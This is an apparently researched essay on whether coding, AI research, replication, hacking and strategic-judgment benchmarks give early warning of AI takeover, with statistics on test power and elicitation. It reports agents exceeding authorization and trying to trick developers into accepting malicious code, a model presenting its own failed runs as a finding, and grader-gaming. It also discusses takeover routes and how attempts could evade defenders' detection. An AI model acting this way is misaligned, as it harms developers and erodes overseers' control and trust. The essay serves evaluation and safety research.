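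Passing an automatic test is also easier than doing work that someone would accept. METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software projects. The writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in ordinary work, and that the gap is growing. He relies partly on figures like those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, where agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

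A rough calculation supports Naam. The leading model in January 2026 had a horizon of about five hours on METR's tasks. If that horizon kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about a day by October. But that month, agents at OpenAI still failed slightly more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Greenblatt had estimated in the spring that horizons on AI companies' internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's. Still, agents can fail real tasks for reasons that METR's setup removes, such as unclear instructions, so part of the gap may be due to the workplace more than the model.

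On easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas, METR's figure is far too low. In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated that the horizon on such tasks was about 20 times longer, and he thought a factor well above 100 was plausible. An AI's ability to repair its own mistakes could produce such a gap. Suppose an AI makes mistakes that would ruin a task at a steady average rate of e per hour, and repairs a share r of them. Its 50% horizon is then ln 2 divided by the rate of unrepaired mistakes, e(1 − r). If it repairs 95% of its mistakes, a twentieth remain, so the horizon is 20 times longer than with no repairs. Repairing 97.5% doubles it again. This is roughly why Greenblatt expects each doubling to come more easily than the last.

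The calculation is too simple in implying that an AI's 90% horizon is about a seventh of its 50% horizon. Greenblatt expected a much wider gap by the end of 2026, with a 50% horizon of years or decades and a 90% horizon of something like hours or days. If he is right, a minority of tasks must fail in ways that more checking does not fix, perhaps because the AI's own tests are wrong or because it stops too soon.

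Greenblatt's own trials are consistent with this. After spending an hour or two writing instructions, he gave AI agents two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years. By his estimate, the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful work, though their code was low quality. He also gave them an AI research problem whose results were easy to check. They made between a few days' and slightly more than a week's progress on it, because they were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which ones to pursue. Since the agents did much worse on this problem even though it was checkable, checkability alone does not explain their success with software. However, three projects are a small sample, and the research problem concerned something that people had already optimized well.

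Greenblatt expects an AI to do much worse on tasks that a developer can grade during training but that it cannot easily check for itself. Knowing that developers can train models on a skill is therefore not enough reason to expect progress as fast as in software.

Taste and judgment are the main remaining limit in his trials. He suggested that they improve slowly because they come mostly from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. He made an exception for kinds of work on which developers have trained a model heavily. He estimated that pretraining had been improving two or three times more slowly than AI overall.

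Almost every route to takeover involves coding. A model that could do months of software work unaided could build the tools for mass hacking, tamper with the code a company uses to train its models, or run experiments on its successor. But a coding score is very weak evidence of which of these, if any, the model could carry out.

### AI research

Benchmarks for AI research set a small problem with a measurable goal. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people and AI agents try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. In April 2026, METR separated the agents' contributions from the human ones. A summary by 4o4-ai gives some reasons for caution. An agent may have met the relevant ideas in its training data, so the result may reflect memory more than invention. The record contains only the ideas that worked, so it doesn't show how many failed first. The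 contest uses a 124-million-parameter model on eight chips, and a trick that works there may fail in the largest training runs.

METR's newer tasks are closer to researchers' daily work. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. According to Newsroom America, the staff found none of them useful. Because the score depends on METR's opinion of what is useful, it is slower to produce and easier to dispute than the result of a speedrun. But the task tests whether models can decide what is worth measuring, which the speedrun does not.

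The alternative is to measure research directly, inside the companies that do it. OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In October, success varied more by the kind of work than between these two task lengths. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

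That last figure is surprising if checkability matters most, because writing code should then be relatively easy. A possible explanation in Greenblatt's post is that systems running across many computers at once are harder to build by small corrections, and that some errors show up only in an expensive full-scale run. Code for serving models often has both properties. Some coding work is hard to check, and that may include a developer's most important systems.

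Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. A rise this large probably reflects a real change, but the share itself is uncertain because Anthropic used ratings from its own models and "leading" a piece of work is open to interpretation.

The share also does not translate directly into speed. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only about 1.35 times. To double the pace this way, AI would have to do half of the work instantly. It could also double the pace by helping people with the parts they still lead, which the 26% does not include.

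METR tried to measure the pace of AI progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using internal data that outsiders do not normally see. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

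The assessment depends on evidence that the public cannot examine. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, and much of that material was ambiguous. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The faster trend appears when the company's unreleased models are included. A government that tests models only at release would therefore see the acceleration late.

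*Pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, is another way to track the pace of progress. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to each correct next token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed set of test data. This means that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. Despite this small difference, GPT-4 could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-3.5 largely could not.

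Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 OpenAI models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major mathematical results, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. At the old rate, the loss would take nearly three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70. At the new rate it would take less than five months, which leaves much less time to prepare.

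OpenAI attributes the sevenfold faster fall in loss mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, so the fall does not mean that AI has made research seven times faster. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. This explains the timing well. If it is right, the fall should slow down once OpenAI has worked through the backlog, whereas a loop in which AI improves AI should keep it steep or make it steeper.

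Broader indexes that combine many benchmarks do not show the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work. Pretraining loss would miss this because it measures only next-token prediction. If METR is right, loss is a useful early measure of the basis for new abilities but a poor measure of what a finished model can do.

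If Greenblatt is right that taste comes mostly from pretraining, the faster fall in loss means that taste could also soon improve much faster than it has so far. He had already named this as a possibility for 2026, but nobody has shown that it is happening. In November, well after the loss began to fall more steeply, METR's staff were still rejecting every evaluation that AI designed.

AI research is the central step in the route to industrial or military superiority, and its speed also matters for the careless-development route. None of the direct measures capture whether the research is careful. A company could double its pace, hand a quarter of its research to AI and halve the loss without anyone learning whether its AI could foresee what the next training method would do.

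### Ranking the four as warning signs

A useful warning sign comes early enough for people to act, still has room to rise, and concerns something close to the harm. None of the four skills does well on all three criteria.

| Skill, best warning sign first | Lead time before harm | Room left in the tests | Closeness to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Probably months or more, but shrinking as research speeds up | Large | Indirect, though it feeds every route |
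| Replication | Uncertain; some warning if models fail at persistence for a while longer | Large for lasting persistence, small for copying | Close |
| Hacking | Almost none | Small, until tests include human defenders | Very close |
| Coding | Long, but mostly used up | Small on easily checked tasks, larger on open-ended ones | Distant |

AI research comes first because both sides of the disagreement have reason to watch it. On the narrow-skill view, it leads almost directly to danger. On the judgment view, faster research is the most likely way for AI to acquire judgment sooner than expected. The main weakness of AI research as a warning sign is that companies own the data and can redact it, which makes it less dependable than a warning sign that a government can test for itself.

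Replication ranks second mainly because of persistence, which may be the last technical obstacle between a serious break-in and an AI that nobody can switch off. Models may still be bad at persistence. The ranking assumes that someone builds a longer test with defenders who respond. On the current evidence alone, replication would rank below hacking.

Hacking tests are the most realistic of the four, so they give little warning. A model that can break into a realistic company network can probably break into some real ones. The tests do give earlier warning of wider misuse. If open models remain 4 to 7 months behind, companies have about that long after a result like Zero Energy to improve their defenses before anyone can download a model with similar skill.

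Coding is the least useful warning sign of the four. Scores have been rising for years without marking any particular danger, and they can hardly rise further on the tasks that are easiest to check. A sudden improvement on open-ended tasks would be more informative, because it would suggest that models' taste had begun to catch up with their checkable skills.

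## Testing strategic judgment, which has no answer key

Testers have to score strategic judgment using later events, an opponent, a market or expert opinion. In early 2025, Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* listed judgment among the abilities that had no known benchmark, following a discussion with people from AI companies, universities and startups. Several tests now exist, but each covers only part of strategic judgment.

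| Part of strategic judgment | Where the answer can come from | Usual wait | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting events and people | The event happens or it does not | Weeks to years | What would have happened after a different move |
| Persuading and negotiating | Opinions, donations or deal terms, before and after | Minutes, or months for lasting effects | People who refuse to listen |
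| Planning under changing conditions | The result of a game or simulation | Hours to days | Opponents who learn over years |
| Allocating resources | Profit on a real budget | Months to years | How much was luck |
| Choosing which problems to work on | Experts' choices, or the results of experiments | Days to months | Good ideas that nobody tried |

### Forecasts

Forecasting is the easiest part of strategic judgment to score. The model gives a probability p that an event will happen, and the tester later records the outcome as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of (p − outcome)², so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Nobody has to judge the model's reasoning, and the model cannot have memorized the answers because they do not exist yet.

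A tester can avoid the wait by using past events and giving the model only information from before they happened. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this with scientific research. It gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared them with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions well but did far worse on specific approaches. The scoring rewards resemblance to what people did, so a model would lose marks for proposing an excellent study that nobody carried out.

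A strategist also has to predict how an opponent would respond to each of several possible moves, but a tester can observe the response only to the move the strategist makes. Randomized experiments avoid this problem because they give different treatments to different groups of people. A tester could ask a model to predict the results of such an experiment before publication. This would test its understanding of people in general, but not of the particular minister or military commander it had to deal with.

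### Games and simulations

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players make private deals and then move at the same time, so anyone can break a promise. It combines negotiation, prediction and planning, and it always produces a result. But if a model plays against six other AI models, a win shows only that it can beat AI models, which may play similarly because they learned from much of the same text. Games against strong human players would be more informative, but they are slow and expensive.

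Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a single-player video game, to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. The player builds a deck of cards while fighting successive enemies, and has to choose cards without knowing exactly what is coming. This takes planning and sensible use of scarce resources, but the enemies follow programmed rules and do not study the player. A developer could also train a model on the game much as on code, so a high score might reflect practice at a checkable task more than any general improvement in planning.

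Simulated workplaces are messier. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, the research firm SemiAnalysis released a test called GDPx in November 2026, with long assignments in eleven fields and a default limit of eight hours per task. In one assignment, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files. The best model scored 12% overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Working out which facts matter is part of strategy. Testing bargaining as well would require a seller who responds, played by a program, another model, or a paid person.

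### Real businesses

Evaluators can grade a plan by how it performs in a real market, without any simulation. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can make $1 million in profit. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on his blog One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick describes a more modest test in which he told Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales staff about park and water projects before the projects go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments, produced the service's first issues, and wrote a marketing plan with proposed prices.

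Mollick could see within hours that the model had done a lot of competent work, but he won't know until late 2027 whether the business can earn $20,000 in a year. Even then, a single success or failure would be weak evidence of the quality of the model's judgment, because the result also depends on luck.

### Persuasion in the laboratory

Persuasion has the best evidence of the five parts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

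The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It also moved opinions 5.9 points further than 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

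Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for the source of the AI's advantage. They let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this coaching did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive. In the same experiment, the researchers limited one version of the AI to a human pace. It sent messages of about 55 words after a delay of a minute and a half, whereas the AI normally sent nearly 300 words almost instantly. The slower version did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

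So most of the AI's lead came from the volume of its arguments. The study gives little reason to think it understood people better than the debaters did, though matching coached champions is already a high standard. Volume is an advantage for an AI that talks to millions of people by text, but it would count for less in a cabinet meeting, where colleagues know each other and have limited patience.

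The effects also faded. At a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The experiment had no opponents, whereas an AI building a political coalition would have to keep its supporters for years while opponents tried to win them back.

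### Persuasion outside the laboratory

People in Hackenburg's experiments had agreed to sit through the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who had not. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first spent eight weeks using a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

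Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. That seems right for mass persuasion by chatbots that people use for other things, but a covert chatbot that has to wait for its topic to come up may get few chances, so the result could reflect a lack of opportunity more than of skill. The researchers also chose the tactic, whereas an AI with good strategic judgment would choose its own targets and moments, and might decide that arguing with ordinary voters about economic policy was a waste of time.

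The open conversation may be the closer comparison for the persuasion route to takeover, because an official who asks an AI for advice has already agreed to listen. However, the official also has human advisers and rivals who will argue back, and the 21-point shift may fade as the effects in Hackenburg's study did. A 1-point shift can also be harmful. If 1% of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates would change by two points, enough to decide a close election.

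Evidence from actual campaigns suggests that getting attention is the hard part of persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that one American campaign in the 2026 midterm elections sent voters text messages from an AI chatbot. Only 1.7% of them replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is two or three of every thousand voters texted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated ads and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is much weaker evidence, because many things affect an election and people may have planned the ads even if AI produced them.

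Laboratory tests can also understate how persuasive AI is. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, compares two tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Contractors' ratings placed its written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human writers on a Reddit debating forum. When Zurich researchers secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on that forum, the accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile for changing people's minds. Some of the accounts lied about who they were, including one that posed as a trauma counselor. Ethical rules normally prevent researchers from testing persuasion like this, but an AI seeking power would not have to follow them. Linch still thinks AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a typical person and a typical professional, because he sees so little effect from it in the world.

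### Experts as the answer key

The only practical way to grade much ordinary professional work is to ask someone who does the job well. Epoch AI grades models this way on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Its staff judge the results against a list of requirements they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% means they could hand the task over to the model. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

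*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, yet the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in about a month while OpenAI's stayed the same.

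The models' mistakes are more informative than the averages. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their text so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. In November, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. A strategist with these habits would misread its own failures and stick to bad plans. However, nobody at Epoch AI was trying to mislead or defeat the models, and the tasks were much shorter than a political campaign, so the study is only indirect evidence about strategy against opponents. It is good evidence that models with similar benchmark scores can differ greatly in the quality of their open-ended work.

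Expert grading is less reliable when the experts disagree. Under30CEO reports that human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time on part of GDPval, an older OpenAI test of professional work. Suppose each comparison has a right answer and every grader independently finds it with probability q. Two graders then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so 71% agreement implies that q is about 82%. A model with flawless judgment would therefore match a single grader only about 82% of the time. Any model with better judgment than the graders would lose marks whenever it was right and they were wrong.

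AI graders would be cheaper, but they have their own biases. Epoch AI found that models ranked their own output above better human work. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz warns that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader will rate highly, even if the user wanted something else. A model's scores could therefore rise because it got better at producing what the grader rates highly, even if its judgment had not improved.

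### Choosing what to work on

Greenblatt thought that research taste was improving slowly, but the newest measurements are mixed. *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments once it has a research problem. The model designs experiments one after another, and a separate AI writes the code for all of them, so the model's own coding ability does not affect the score. A model that reaches the same result as an expert with half the computing power counts as having twice the taste. On each of the eight tasks, the model is compared with the best attempt by at least two human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

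Computing efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Sherburn scores models by the quality of their final result, the doubling time is 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The models may have learned to reach a given result with fewer wasted experiments, without getting much better at reaching results they couldn't reach before.

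TasteVal gives the model a problem, but a strategist has to decide which problems are worth attention. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tests choosing research questions and designing studies separately. Graders compare the models' work with the published work of Jim Snyder, a leading political economist, without knowing which is which. According to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (Yang, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, GPT-6.2 Astra's study designs won 93% of the comparisons, while GPT-4's had won 9%. At choosing questions, no OpenAI model won more than half, and only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder. Almost all of the improvement in design has come since January 2026, with no matching improvement in choosing questions.

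A much larger trial had similar results. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes 936 AI agents that produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. People set the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses and methods. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' studies scored higher on rigor and clarity but lower on novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. Some of these ratings came from language models that read only the text, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain.

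Anthropic found a similar weakness in a biology exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the company's report of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment," such as overrating the novelty of small variations on existing work. Most of the participating experts still said they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without the model. A model with poor judgment about what is important can evidently still be very useful to people who can supply that judgment themselves.

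Testers can also ask models to choose between projects. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers rate AI safety proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers discussed their disagreements before finalizing their scores, and the team kept only pairs of proposals on which the raters felt strongly confident. Even so, the team estimates that other human researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Since the answer key is the raters' opinion, the model might be right about some of the pairs where it disagreed with them.

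An AI company could make a better answer key from its unpublished experiments. It would show a model the plans for two completed projects and ask which had worked better. The model could not recall the answers, provided that none of the results had entered its training data. A company with hundreds of old experiments could build such a test without waiting for new results. But the test would leave out every project that the company's researchers had rejected, including any they were wrong to reject.

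### Small samples and slow answers

Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Most judgment tests have little of it because every item is expensive to write, run or grade. If a model gets a share p of n yes-or-no items right, the 95% interval for its true success rate is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 50 items and a score of 50%, the standard error is about 7 points, so the 95% interval extends 14 points either way, from 36% to 64%. Halving that margin to 7 points takes four times as many items, or 200. On the 92 pairs in TASTE, Fable 5's score of 60% has an interval from about 50% to 70%. The model is probably worse than the human researchers, and it might be doing no better than chance.

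Comparing two models takes even more items. If one model's true success rate is 45% and another's is 55%, a tester needs about 390 items per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer are enough if both models answer the same items, because some items are hard for both.

Long games and simulations contain fewer independent items than they appear to. If a tester scores 50 decisions from ten negotiations, five from each, an early mistake may spoil the later decisions in that negotiation. If decisions within a negotiation have a correlation of 0.5, the 50 decisions carry only about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the interval widens to 24 points either way. In a test that uses real businesses, a tester would need about 60 businesses per model to distinguish a model with a 30% success rate from one with a 10% success rate. At Suleyman's figure of $100,000 per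 business, that would cost $6 million per model.

The Epoch AI comparison also has few tasks. If the November round had 11, as in October, the uncertainty in the 17-point gap depends on how much the gap varied across them. If the standard deviation of the gap was 20 points, the confidence interval would extend about 13 points either way, and the gap would be convincing. If it was 30 points, the interval would extend about 20 points either way, and Fable's lead might be due to chance.

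Adding test items does not make the answers arrive sooner. Hackenburg and colleagues finished their main experiments in May 2026 but did not learn how long the effects lasted until September, by which time developers had released stronger models than any in the study. If a question takes a year to settle, the score describes a model that is at least a year old. If taste doubles every three months, as efficiency on TasteVal has recently done, the newest models would by then be 16 times better than the tested model. If it doubles every 14.6 months, they would be about 1.8 times better. A year's delay could therefore make a warning useless or only somewhat late, depending on a rate the tester may not know.

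Testers can shorten the delay by asking about events a few weeks away, but such questions test short-range judgment, which may improve at a different rate from the ability to plan over years. Asking about both near and distant events would at least show whether a model does worse as the questions reach further ahead, though the results for the most distant events would still come late.

### Whether strategic judgment can be scored at all

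One objection to these scores is that strategic judgment depends too much on context for them to mean much. A negotiator who excels in one country may be ineffective in another, and a skilled general may be a poor chief executive. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* also describes strategic skill as dependent on context and not a single capability. The objection is especially serious for anyone who wants to set a threshold. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that a threshold should be convenient to measure, correspond closely to the feared harm, and be clear enough that experts agree on whether a model has crossed it. No current test of judgment comes close to meeting all three conditions.

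The usual reply is that imperfect measures can still rank models and show trends. A student who improves on many school exams has probably learned something, even though no single exam fully measures intelligence. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this idea to AI benchmarks.

The reply is only partly convincing for rankings, because a tester could change the ranking by choosing a different test. Epoch AI's graders rated Fable 5.2 well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable in OpenAI's results, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That comparison was slightly uneven, since Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, but the two tests may also reward different things.

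The reply is stronger for trends, as long as the tester repeats the same test and scores each part separately. Hall and Myers could see that study design improved sharply in early 2026 while the choice of questions lagged behind. An average of the two would have suggested steady progress in research taste and hidden that question choice was stuck. A similarly steep rise in question choice would be important news, even though nobody could say which score corresponds to the judgment of a capable statesman.

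To find that level, testers would need elite people to take the same tests, and current studies have drawn on only a few kinds of elite people. Hackenburg and colleagues used world champion debaters, but they note that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better. Hall and Myers used one eminent scholar's published work. None of these studies had a baseline from the kind of human group that matters on the judgment view, such as a government with its diplomats and intelligence services.

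## Deciding whether a low score means the skill is missing

A high score on a fair test shows that a model has a skill, but a low score may mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the test failed to bring it out. Developers who want to release a model have a reason to prefer the first explanation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because other people may later get the model to do more than the developer did.

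### Weak settings and small budgets

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects the model to the game. That harness carried forward only the notes the model wrote. With a harness that also preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, the same model scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000.

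The same problem had already come up with a weaker model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after a similar change. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to figure out the game again at each move. OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding a more favorable test, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support its finding. ARC Prize still reports the standard score to compare models on equal terms. That makes sense for a leaderboard, but a safety test has to measure what a model can do when someone sets it up well.

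These results are not isolated. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR in which elicitation changed scores on some agent tasks much more than switching between model versions did. The choice of tasks matters too, as the 20-fold gap between two estimates of coding horizons showed.

Too small a computing budget has become another common cause of low scores. Until late 2025, giving a model more tokens on a hacking task did little to improve its results. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that newer models keep improving as the budget grows, and that they solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of slightly over 5 points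 per doubling. A developer with a threshold at 20% would miss that model if it tested with only 2 million tokens.

The runs cost AISI only about $10 each on average, so cost was a weak reason for a small budget. It is becoming a stronger reason, since AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) puts some current evaluations at hundreds of millions of tokens. Fixed caps also make progress look slower than it is, because they hide more of the ability of newer models. Those models gained the most from extra computing in AISI's tests on seven benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

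A model that runs out of tokens would not necessarily have succeeded with more. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failures on a hacking benchmark, yet its success rate had barely risen as it approached the limit. More tokens might still have helped, since AISI saw some tasks solved only after 10 million, so the tester has to rerun the test with a larger budget to find out.

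Some failures have more ordinary causes. A bug in the test software can mark a correct answer wrong. Gekker and colleagues note that under pass-or-fail scoring, a model that gets 90% of a procedure right but makes a mistake at the last step scores zero. Wording also matters, even in grade-school arithmetic. Of the problems it had failed in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), the median model could solve 64% under at least one other phrasing but only 28% under most phrasings, so many of these skills were present but unreliable.

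### What a run of failures proves

Suppose a model fails all 30 of its attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 30 independent failures is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 9.5%. So the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than about 10% of the time. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

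A success rate far below 10% can still be dangerous. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 74% chance of failing 30 independent attempts in a row (0.99³⁰), so a 30-attempt test will usually miss the skill. In 1,000 independent attempts, the same model has over a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

Repeating the whole task is an impractical way to rule out rare successes. To be 95% confident that an AI has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, a tester would need about 58,000 runs without a success. At $10 a run, that would cost more than $500,000 for one task.

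Testing the steps separately requires much less testing. If a model completes each of a task's five steps 40% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete the whole task about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), so 30 attempts at the whole task will probably all fail. Thirty attempts at each step would show that the model can already do every step some of the time.

As with replication, the attempts may not be independent. For example, two models might both succeed in 1% of attempts on average. The first has a 1% chance against any target, while the second always breaks into 1% of targets and never into the rest. After 1,000 attempts on a single target, the first will almost certainly have broken in, but the second still has only a 1% chance of success. With one attempt on each of 1,000 different targets, both will almost certainly break into at least one. A tester can tell these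 models apart only by making several attempts on each of many targets.

Defenders who notice a failure change the arithmetic too. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability a of ending the series, the chance of ever succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p)a).

If each attempt by an AI has a 1% chance of success (p), and each failure has a 1% chance of getting it caught and stopped (a), the AI has about a 50% chance of eventually succeeding. That chance falls to about 9% if a is 10%, and to 1% if every failure gets it caught. A test without defenders can estimate p but not a.

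AISI's own tests ended suddenly this way in July 2026. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes 122 attempts by seven models on simulated company networks. In 10 of them, agents took actions that AISI had not authorized, and one agent tried to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code. Monitoring flagged a connection through Tor, an anonymizing network, and AISI shut down the running tests within about an hour. An attacker could lose all its attempts at once in the same way if they share machines or accounts, but would be harder to stop if it spread them out.

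### The best attempt and the dependable one

On a checkable task, an AI can try many exploits, see which one runs and keep it, so the right score is whether any attempt succeeded. The standard measure for this is pass@k, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* names pass rates as the main statistics it reports from pre-release testing.

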